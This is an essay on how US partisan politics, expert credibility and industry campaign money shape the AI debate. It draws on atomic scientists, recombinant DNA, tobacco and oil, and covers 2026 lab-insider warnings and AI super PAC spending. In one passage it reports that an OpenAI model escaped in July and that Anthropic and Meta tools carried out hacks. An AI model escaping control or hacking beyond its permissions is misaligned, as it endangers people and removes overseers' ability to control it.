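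Voters therefore hear conflicting messages from their own party. A Republican who hears the president say one thing and an industry critic such as Senator Hawley say another has no single party position to adopt. In Zaller's terms, both messages come from a trusted source, and they partly cancel out. Republican opinion has still become more favorable to AI, perhaps because the president reaches far more people than a senator does.

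The leaders aren't polarised by party, though they are moving that way on how far Washington should restrain AI companies. The White House has repeatedly tried to override state laws, and each attempt gives Democrats something to oppose together and associates the president with one side. On climate, too, prominent Republicans such as McCain kept dissenting from their party for years after the parties had begun to separate, so the dissenters in 2026 are weak evidence that AI will stay an exception to party polarisation.

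Researchers could measure this with Green and colleagues' method, by training a program on what members of Congress have written about AI since 2022 and checking whether it predicts their party more accurately each year. For voters, the most direct test would be the design that Flores and colleagues used. Researchers would describe the same rule, such as outside audits of AI developers, to every respondent and attribute it at random to Trump, to leading Democrats, to both, or to nobody. If support hardly changed depending on who was named, leaders would have less power to divide the public than the climate case suggests.

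### Other countries

Leaders in other democracies divide over AI more clearly along left-right lines, at least in the parliamentary speeches about work that Chueri and Törnberg studied. The United States is unusual in having prominent critics of AI companies on the populist right.

The evidence about voters outside the United States is thinner. Supporters of the German Greens favored rules for AI more than other Germans did, as Democrats did in the United States, and Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI were associated with political views in a sample that included Canadians. These results suggest that the tendency to divide isn't unique to the United States. The seven-country study of COVID-19 suggests that party cues also influence people in other countries.

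But the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied rarely discussed AI and work, so few voters can have learned their party's position from those debates. In Canada in 2020, right-wing people were somewhat less worried about COVID-19 than left-wing people, but the difference stayed small while party leaders agreed with one another. European and Canadian leaders could still keep divisions over AI small, provided they agree on a position before voters start paying attention to what they say about it.

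## Who is believed once everyone is talking

In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had American students read an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. They told some students that the author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others that the article came from Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. A net 36 percent of the first group moved towards the article's conclusion, but the second group showed no net change. A month later, across the four topics that Hovland and Weiss tested, the trusted sources no longer had more effect on students' opinions than the distrusted ones.

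Pravda's editors could have consulted Soviet physicists who understood reactors, but the students discounted the article because of whose side Pravda was on. People judge a speaker's motives as well as knowledge, and motives matter more when an issue becomes political. Most voters can't check an argument for themselves, as specialists can, but nearly all of them have an opinion about whether a speaker is on their side.

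People also have more speakers to choose from. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. Someone who has never heard of Bengio can still judge the statement by the other signatories.

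### The atomic scientists' movement

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed thousands of scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and other sites. In June 1945 a group in Chicago told the government that a surprise attack with the bomb would lead to an arms race. Their warning had little effect, and secrecy kept the public from hearing it. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August, scientists formed associations at the main laboratories. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding 2004), they still said little in public for two months, at the War Department's request.

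The atomic scientists began campaigning in October, when the Truman administration backed the May-Johnson bill. It would have given a part-time commission control over nearly all atomic research, with long prison terms for breaking secrecy rules. The scientists feared that military officers would run the commission. The House committee planned one day of hearings and heard only from people close to the War Department. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had petitioned against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, went to Washington with colleagues to protest, and the committee added a second day.

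*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the movement's slogan as "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" The first part meant that other countries' physicists would soon work out how to build an atomic bomb. The scientists argued that no country could defend itself against one, so only international control could prevent an arms race. They also wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States, and thought secrecy would damage research and democracy, because voters can't judge a policy that the government hides from them.

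The atomic scientists had little money and almost no political experience. Their new Federation of Atomic Scientists began with a small office and one secretary, and 17 of its 23 delegates in Washington in November 1945 were under 35. But senators wanted to understand the bomb, and the scientists could explain it. The laboratories sent representatives to meet senators three times a week. When Senator Brien McMahon set up a special committee on atomic energy, the physicist Edward Condon became its adviser, and the committee's members spent much of the autumn learning nuclear physics. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the scientists also gained the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a federation of labour unions.

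Politicians could find eminent scientists on the other side. Oppenheimer and two other senior physicists, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, publicly endorsed the May-Johnson bill. They had advised the government throughout the war and trusted it more than their junior colleagues did. Another senior adviser, Arthur Compton, objected to the bill's secrecy rules but thought scientists should make clear when they were giving political opinions as ordinary citizens. The younger scientists mostly refused to separate their roles as scientists and citizens, because they thought the bomb had made physics political.

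Truman dropped the May-Johnson bill before the end of the year, and McMahon introduced a replacement in December. In February 1946, Canada announced that it had uncovered a Soviet spy ring. Letters to Congress in support of McMahon's bill dwindled. General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for leaks about the bomb. Congress changed the title of the bill's section on information from "dissemination" to "control," added a committee to represent the military, and made some intentional leaks punishable by death.

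Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The scientists won a commission of five civilians, which took over from the army the following January. They lost much of the argument about secrecy, although the museum credits them with relaxing the restrictions on sharing research. They also failed to get international control, which they wanted most. Negotiations at the United Nations were deadlocked by the spring of 1948.

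By then their opponents were attacking their loyalty. J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman who had fought civilian control, became chairman of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which looked for communists. In March 1948 the committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", though nobody suggested that he didn't understand physics. The historian Jessica Wang's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (2001) explains that the committee never accused him of a specific improper act. The committee instead listed his associations with foreigners and left-wing people, and his support for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union.

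Truman defended Condon, scientific societies issued statements supporting him, and 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. Thomas later went to prison for payroll fraud. But the accusations hurt Condon's career for years. The navy cancelled his security clearance in 1954, after four boards had cleared him, and New York University withdrew a job offer. Other scientists could see that political activity might damage their careers too.

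The movement also began to police itself. In July 1946, just before the act became law, its education committee dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, after colleagues worried that his writing followed the communist line. Drueding describes memos telling members to keep their political opinions separate from scientific facts, as Compton had wanted.

The loyalty campaign was one reason the scientists lost influence. Another was that they had won the domestic law they wanted and, after the deadlock at the United Nations, no longer agreed on what to ask for. Some wanted a world government, while others thought the country should prepare for war. A fundraising committee chaired by Albert Einstein raised nearly $100,000 from its first appeal in 1946, but stopped asking for money in June 1948 because its members couldn't agree on a message. The federation, by then renamed the Federation of American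 Scientists, still had nearly 2,500 members that year, according to its *Our History*.

The civilian commission disappointed the scientists. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that by the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a scientist who had campaigned for the commission, was complaining that it was afraid to upset conservatives in Congress and the armed forces. It then became the centre of the closed circle that Baumgartner and Jones describe in their history of nuclear power, and the next generation of dissenting scientists had to fight the institution their predecessors had created.

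### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object. One of Berg's students was interested in growing the virus's genes in a bacterium, and the usual laboratory bacterium was related to one that lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other scientists, and in 1974 he and several prominent colleagues publicly asked biologists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments.

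In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter physical and biological barriers for more dangerous experiments. Maxine Singer, a biologist at the National Institutes of Health, arranged a panel of lawyers, but scientists chose the participants and framed the problem mainly as one of laboratory safety. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised the meeting as insular.

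The biologists had hoped to settle the matter among themselves, but towns, state legislatures and Congress took it up. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, argues that the scientists, by restricting themselves, endangered the freedom their work depended on. He ran the NIH during the controversy and spent years defending that freedom, but his point is reasonable. Once biologists announced that an experiment might be dangerous, it was hard to tell people living near a laboratory that the risk was none of their business.

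Harvard University was planning a more secure laboratory for this research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with Harvard, learned of it from a newspaper. He called a hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its safety guidelines. In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not know the abbreviations. He also asks whether scientists ever make mistakes, exercise poor judgment or have accidents, and part of the crowd applauds.

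Scientists spoke on both sides, so the councillors couldn't simply defer to the experts. Mark Ptashne of Harvard defended the research, while Ruth Hubbard, also of Harvard, and Jonathan King of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were among its critics. After a second hearing on 7 July, the councillors voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the two riskiest classes of experiment and set up a board of citizens to study the question.

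None of the board's nine members did scientific research, though several worked in public health. Its chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor who sold heating oil. The city manager had considered appointing a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but rejected the idea because he thought it would encourage antagonism, as he explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He wanted people who had not taken a side and could listen to both.

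In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under additional rules. The council adopted its recommendations unanimously the next month, with the support of Vellucci, who had wanted a ban. The city's rules built on the federal guidelines and, according to the National Library of Medicine, also required laboratory technicians on the oversight committees and specific safety training for workers. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, so the rules didn't drive the industry away.

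The scientists got most of what they wanted, but they had to get it from people with no stake in the research. Some critics thought the process still favoured Harvard. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists and activists, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the speakers on both sides and that experiments classed as less dangerous could continue during the moratorium. The group had wanted a national moratorium on a much wider range of work.

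The Cambridge board's work suggests that citizens can assess a technical dispute without just choosing the side they like better. But its members were chosen for their willingness to listen to both sides, and they had several months to answer one local question. Voters are not selected this way, and most will never get that much time to examine an argument about AI.

### Trust in scientists since 2019

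Democrats and Republicans in the United States once had nearly equal confidence in scientists. In surveys by the Pew Research Center in 2019, about nine in ten Democrats and eight in ten Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public interest. By October 2023 the figures were 86 percent for Democrats and 61 percent for Republicans, and a year later they were 88 percent and 66 percent.

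Republicans account for most of the decline in confidence in scientists. Their confidence fell during the argument over COVID-19, as scientists became associated with lockdowns and vaccine requirements, which many Republicans opposed. Most Republicans still trust scientists, but scientists are less useful as neutral messengers than they were in 2019. Pew also asked about scientists in general, while voters may think of an AI researcher as either a scientist or a technology company employee, and those groups have very different reputations.

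Trust in the news media is even more partisan. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media for political information at least most of the time, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. Republicans can therefore give less weight to a trusted scientist's warning when they read it in a newspaper. Social media would not solve this problem, since only about two in ten people in either party trusted it. Only 12 percent of all Americans trusted AI chatbots, so few people would accept a chatbot's account of its own dangers.

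### Speaking against one's own interest

Distrusted speakers can still persuade people by saying something that seems to hurt their own side. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 with statements about the power of courts and prosecutors. A convicted criminal changed few minds when he argued that they had too much power, but he was about as persuasive as a public official when he argued that they needed more. Readers could not explain the second argument by self-interest, so they took it more seriously.

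In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river was more persuasive when readers believed that the politician had ties to business or was addressing the company's supporters. Similarly, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false claims about climate change worked best when they came from Republicans, who were going against their party's usual position by accepting climate science.

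These results depend on what the audience thinks the speaker's interests are. The criminal's interest in weak courts was obvious, but people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses when its employees call its product dangerous. The same warning can therefore seem like a damaging admission to some people and marketing to others.

### Whom people trust on AI

Companies and governments both enter the debate with little public trust. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. AI experts in a companion survey were only slightly more trusting. A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that people had more confidence in universities and research institutions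 than in companies or governments.

These surveys measured whom people trust to build or regulate AI, which isn't quite the same as whom they believe about it. Someone may distrust OpenAI's intentions and still assume that its engineers know what its models can do. Anthropic has a much better reputation than OpenAI in the Axios ranking, so people may find a warning more convincing from an Anthropic employee than from an OpenAI employee.

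Geoffrey Hinton has the advantages of an insider but no longer works for an AI company. His research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. He left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. He has said that part of him regrets his life's work. This is close to the kind of statement Walster and her colleagues studied, because he is casting doubt on the achievement that made him famous.

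Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that Hinton recently warned Congress that it had "maybe a year" left to act. Senator Bernie Sanders argues for a pause by citing Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. This gives Hinton's warning a much larger audience, but also associates it with a democratic socialist. Other famous researchers disagree with Hinton, including Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with him and Bengio and has long dismissed fears of extinction. A politician who dislikes Hinton's conclusion can therefore cite an expert of similar standing, as supporters of the May-Johnson bill could cite Oppenheimer.

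Pope Leo XIV has no technical authority, but he doesn't sell AI or run for office, and American Catholics vote for both parties in large numbers. He has said that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and that AI raises similar questions. He wrote about AI in an encyclical, a formal letter setting out Church teaching. In their report on the midterms, Birnbaum and Allison cite it as a warning that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor. Political journalists thus connected the encyclical with an economic argument that voters were already having.

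Leo has an audience in both parties, but the response to an earlier encyclical suggests that he may have more trouble persuading both. In 2015 Pope Francis published an encyclical on climate change and the environment. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after its release and found that liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also considered the pope less credible on the subject. However, climate change was already a partisan issue by then, and AI is much less so.

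### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. It also described the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the American government to back international work on methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

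Some of the AI company staff who wanted to be able to slow the arrival of superintelligence were senior. *Import AI 467* lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jack Clark, who wrote it and is himself a cofounder of Anthropic, called such statements essential. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other technology companies signed a letter calling for collective action to prepare for superintelligence. The companies had taken up part of the message, although preparing for superintelligence is a weaker demand than being able to slow its arrival.

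The warnings in September were blunter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. In posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives were more frightened in private than in public.

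Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with him. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, though he thought the risk from existing models was low. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said companies kept developing AI because of commercial incentives and because they believed less responsible rivals would otherwise get ahead.

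Recent statements and incidents at other AI companies, and at Anthropic itself, made the Anthropic insiders' warning easier to believe than it would have been a year earlier. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had described AI's progress as frightening only days before. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* notes that after OpenAI's model escaped in July, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI tools had carried out hacks too.

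The message reached people well outside the field. Hubinger's first post received more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the argument to readers who had never followed it. That month, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The British government responded to Coxon's claims by stressing that it tests advanced models.

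The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), and President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (CNA, 2026, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). So within a week, people could judge the warning by their opinion of Trump or Sanders without considering what Coxon or Hubinger knew.

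Coxon also found that credibility wasn't enough. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that he wanted to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity, because specific scenarios were hard to convey. The atomic scientists didn't have this problem, because people had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

### Honesty or promotion

Some experts think warnings that AI might overpower humanity serve the companies building it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, told CityNews that the arguments are science fiction and help the labs recruit certain kinds of people. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Such warnings imply that the companies' products are very capable, which may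 attract investors.

The warnings could also lead to rules that suit large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford safety staff and outside audits more easily than small rivals can. If the government helped coordinate a slower pace, the leading companies might stay ahead.

This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He gave up his job, accused his former employers of irresponsibility and urged other researchers to demand different conditions. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, but saying publicly that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help it sell shares. Hubinger's fears also predate Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. In 2019, he was the lead author of a paper on how a trained AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended.

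Company statements deserve more suspicion. A company gives up very little by signing a letter about preparation if it keeps training larger models. Even the July statement, which called for the means to slow the whole industry, did not commit any signatory's employer to slowing down. They had a reason, since a company that stops alone may fall behind a competitor. But a company can give the same reason for staying in the race while warning about it.

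The two explanations can both be true. A researcher may sincerely fear extinction while that fear helps the company recruit, and people who worry about AI may join a laboratory because they think it is better to have careful people there. The evidence suggests that individual researchers are sincere, but the promotional explanation is more plausible for what companies choose to say and when.

However, the researchers' estimates can be sincere and still wrong. Hubinger knows far more than most people about how AI models behave, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. His figure of more than 10 percent is a judgment, and other researchers with similar knowledge give much lower figures. Working at a laboratory makes him a strong witness about what his colleagues believe and whether they have a plan, but it helps him less in predicting what will happen to the world.

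### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. He was reacting to a claim made the week before by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge had said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, by working with the company's Claude model. Wang wanted the industry to put safety first and rejected what he called a "handover" of society to AI.

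Progressive politicians took up Wang's warning at once. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked how many more engineers would have to speak before Congress regulated the industry. She called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders called the warning "scary stuff" and also called for a national moratorium on data centres, which Wang hadn't proposed. Jon Favreau, a podcast host and former speechwriter for Barack Obama, reacted with alarm. All three could criticise the industry by quoting one of its own executives.

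Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post but noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models and the United States to negotiate an agreement with China. He also thought the public debate should stop taking its lead from the industry. Other critics rejected the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that superintelligence wasn't coming and that the danger was the people who control the technology.

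The argument then turned to what people inside Anthropic wanted. On 25 November Axios reported that some of its employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Wang and Altman both spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting an AI system carry out a task, such as driving a car, and letting it govern society. Axios stood by its report.

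In July, employees of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same statement. Four months later, their leaders were competing to be seen as the ones who would keep humans in control. Wang and Altman run rivals to Anthropic and had an obvious interest in that comparison, but the question was serious, and some of Anthropic's own staff had apparently raised it. Like the charges against Condon, it concerned loyalty more than competence. Outsiders can test what Claude does, but they have much less evidence of what its developers privately hope for.

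## How industry and campaign money enter the argument

Money from AI companies and their investors went to opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that wants stricter rules for AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the largest donors to a group that wants lighter ones.

A company has little reason to spend money on public opinion when no law is about to pass. Once rules are likely, one clause in a bill can cost or save the company billions of dollars, so it has a financial reason to promote a view of the problem whose obvious solution suits it.

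Public attention can also make this money less effective. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies have the most influence on issues voters ignore, because officials then depend on the companies' lobbyists and expertise. When voters are watching, a politician has more to lose by siding with an unpopular industry. A sudden increase in campaign spending may therefore mean that an industry's quieter influence has stopped working.

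Interest groups have several tools, and Americans can find out more about some than others.

| Tool | What it aims to change | What the public can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Election spending by super PACs | Who wins, and what other politicians dare to say | The donors, unless a donor is a group that keeps its own donors secret |
| Issue advertising | Which problem people think about | Often not the donors, if a non-profit pays |
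| Research and advocacy groups | Which experts and arguments other people can cite | Whatever the group chooses to publish |
| Paid influencers | Who delivers the message | Often nothing |
| Attacks on opponents' motives | Whom people believe | Who paid, if the attack is an election advertisement |

### Tobacco, oil and the promotion of doubt

In the early 1950s, medical researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies responded in 1954 by setting up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives to fund science instead of shunning it, so that they could publicize the views of researchers who doubted the link.

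The tobacco companies' own papers later showed that they were trying to create doubt about whether smoking was harmful. Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) quotes a 1969 industry memo: "Doubt is our product." In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, a lobby group, reminded its president that the industry had spent nearly twenty years "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to SourceWatch. The companies didn't have to win the scientific argument, because a smoker who thought the question was still open could go on smoking, and a legislator could wait for more research.

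Whistleblowers and lawsuits made these papers public, and a 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies. Companies then changed their argument in court. The historian Robert Proctor told Medical Xpress that the companies now said everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame.

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto climate treaty, staff from the American Petroleum Institute, Exxon, Chevron, an electricity company and several advocacy groups drafted a similar plan, the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). They wanted to stop relying on the cost of the treaty because, they wrote, that argument made it easy to portray Americans as caring more about their lifestyle than about the rest of humanity. Doubt about the science would put the country in "a stronger moral position".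 They also had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the treaty after being told that some scientists thought the evidence was insufficient.

The group planned to train five scientists who were new to the debate to speak to reporters, set up a $5 million information centre for Congress and the media, and send teaching materials to schools. Victory would come when ordinary people and reporters accepted uncertainty about climate science as "conventional wisdom". The group might measure progress by the share of news articles that raised questions about the science.

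The draft doesn't show how much of the plan anyone paid for. It also exaggerates how much companies had neglected the science until then. Geoffrey Supran, who researches the oil industry, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon had set out in 1988 and 1989 to emphasise scientific uncertainty, and that coal and electricity companies planned in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

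*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) provides better evidence of what the public was told. The paper classifies 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company by whether each accepted that climate change was real and caused by people. Of the documents that took a position, 80 percent of the internal ones and 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers accepted this. Only 12 percent of the companies' paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did, while 81 percent expressed doubt. The paper does not count doubts from the years when scientists still reasonably had them. ExxonMobil replied that it had researched the subject openly and that its critics had picked out damaging statements.

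A company can pay for research without deceiving anyone. The evidence against the tobacco and oil companies is that they told the public something different from what they knew or said internally.

### Fairshake

Companies can also influence a law without mentioning its subject to voters. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent $133 million on congressional candidates, according to Birnbaum and Allison, mostly through a super PAC called Fairshake and its affiliates. The ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. In California's Senate primary, Fairshake spent about $10 million attacking the Democrat Katie Porter over her campaign donations. In Ohio, the industry helped defeat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee.

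Voters who see this kind of advertisement, about honesty or the cost of living, may never learn who paid for it or why, but other politicians do learn and can work out what might happen to them if they oppose the industry. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency tied to the value of the dollar. Fairshake probably helped, but so did the election of a president who supported cryptocurrency.

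AI investors copied the method. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Fairshake and then Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman. But AI is harder to defend this way. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency. Most voters had no strong view of it, so a politician could please the industry without annoying them.

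### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its stated aim is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Public First started a few months later to oppose it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One light national standard | Stricter rules, and no federal override of state laws |
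| Run by | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican |
| Largest known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
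| Non-profit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

The first group of donors has given Leading the Future $125 million in total, according to election filings examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, which passes money to its three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election records for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic forbade the use of its money on elections. The gift can still increase campaign spending, because paying for a non-profit's other work leaves more of its remaining money for campaigns.

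Both networks also make their money hard to follow. Public First Action can take donations without naming the donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's findings, Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so the public can't easily see who ended up with it. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way breaks disclosure rules.

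Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks praised Donald Trump to Republicans and attacked him to Democrats. Leading the Future funded one advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior", and another praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA". Public First's super PACs did the same with a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

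Public First says voters want stricter rules, but it chose to talk about other subjects. Like its opponents, it probably did so because very few voters made AI their main issue.

### The Manhattan primary

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. He had written the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with over $100 million in revenue to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, when he was far from being the front-runner.

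The first advertisement against Bores was about AI. It said his law would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and lead to job losses in New York, and that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls the claim about his backers inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

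Common Dreams' *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'* (2026) describes how the network moved to a different subject in January, with an advertisement that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a software company whose technology immigration officers use in deportations. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors. A former employee pointed out that Democrats who disliked Palantir would never guess who was paying for the attack.

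Bores's supporters also used whatever arguments they thought would win votes. A super PAC funded by the billionaire Chris Larsen ran advertisements blaming AI for noisy data centres that drained the water supply, although the RAISE Act was about the safety of AI models. Jobs and Democracy cited the attacks on Bores as proof that he would stand up to corporations.

Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by about four points in June. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a larger total than Sledge because she includes other AI-linked groups. She counts $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, so more AI money supported him than opposed him. Lasher had been the favourite and had endorsements from the governor and the retiring congressman, as well as $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

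Nobody can tell how Bores would have done without the attacks. They may have cost him votes, but they also made him famous and attracted donors. In March each network showed Transformer a poll suggesting that its own advertising was working. Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a representative who would leave the industry alone. Lasher promised to pursue the same rules for AI, and told both companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

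But the intended audience may have been other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was warning them not to regulate AI without the industry's input, while Public First was promising to support those who did.

### The retreat, and the advertisements that did mention AI

The networks spent much less on the general election. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures. Public First had spent $1.1 million. Only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending over the whole campaign went to contested general-election races.

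Leading the Future's explanation is that money does more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. This is a good reason to spend early, and Public First did so too. But campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had also realised how unpopular it was, and other evidence supports them. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after the Manhattan race, when OpenAI's employees objected to his spending, and in October the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both decisions.

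The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She still lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republicans lost in many places that day, so her defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurts a candidate.

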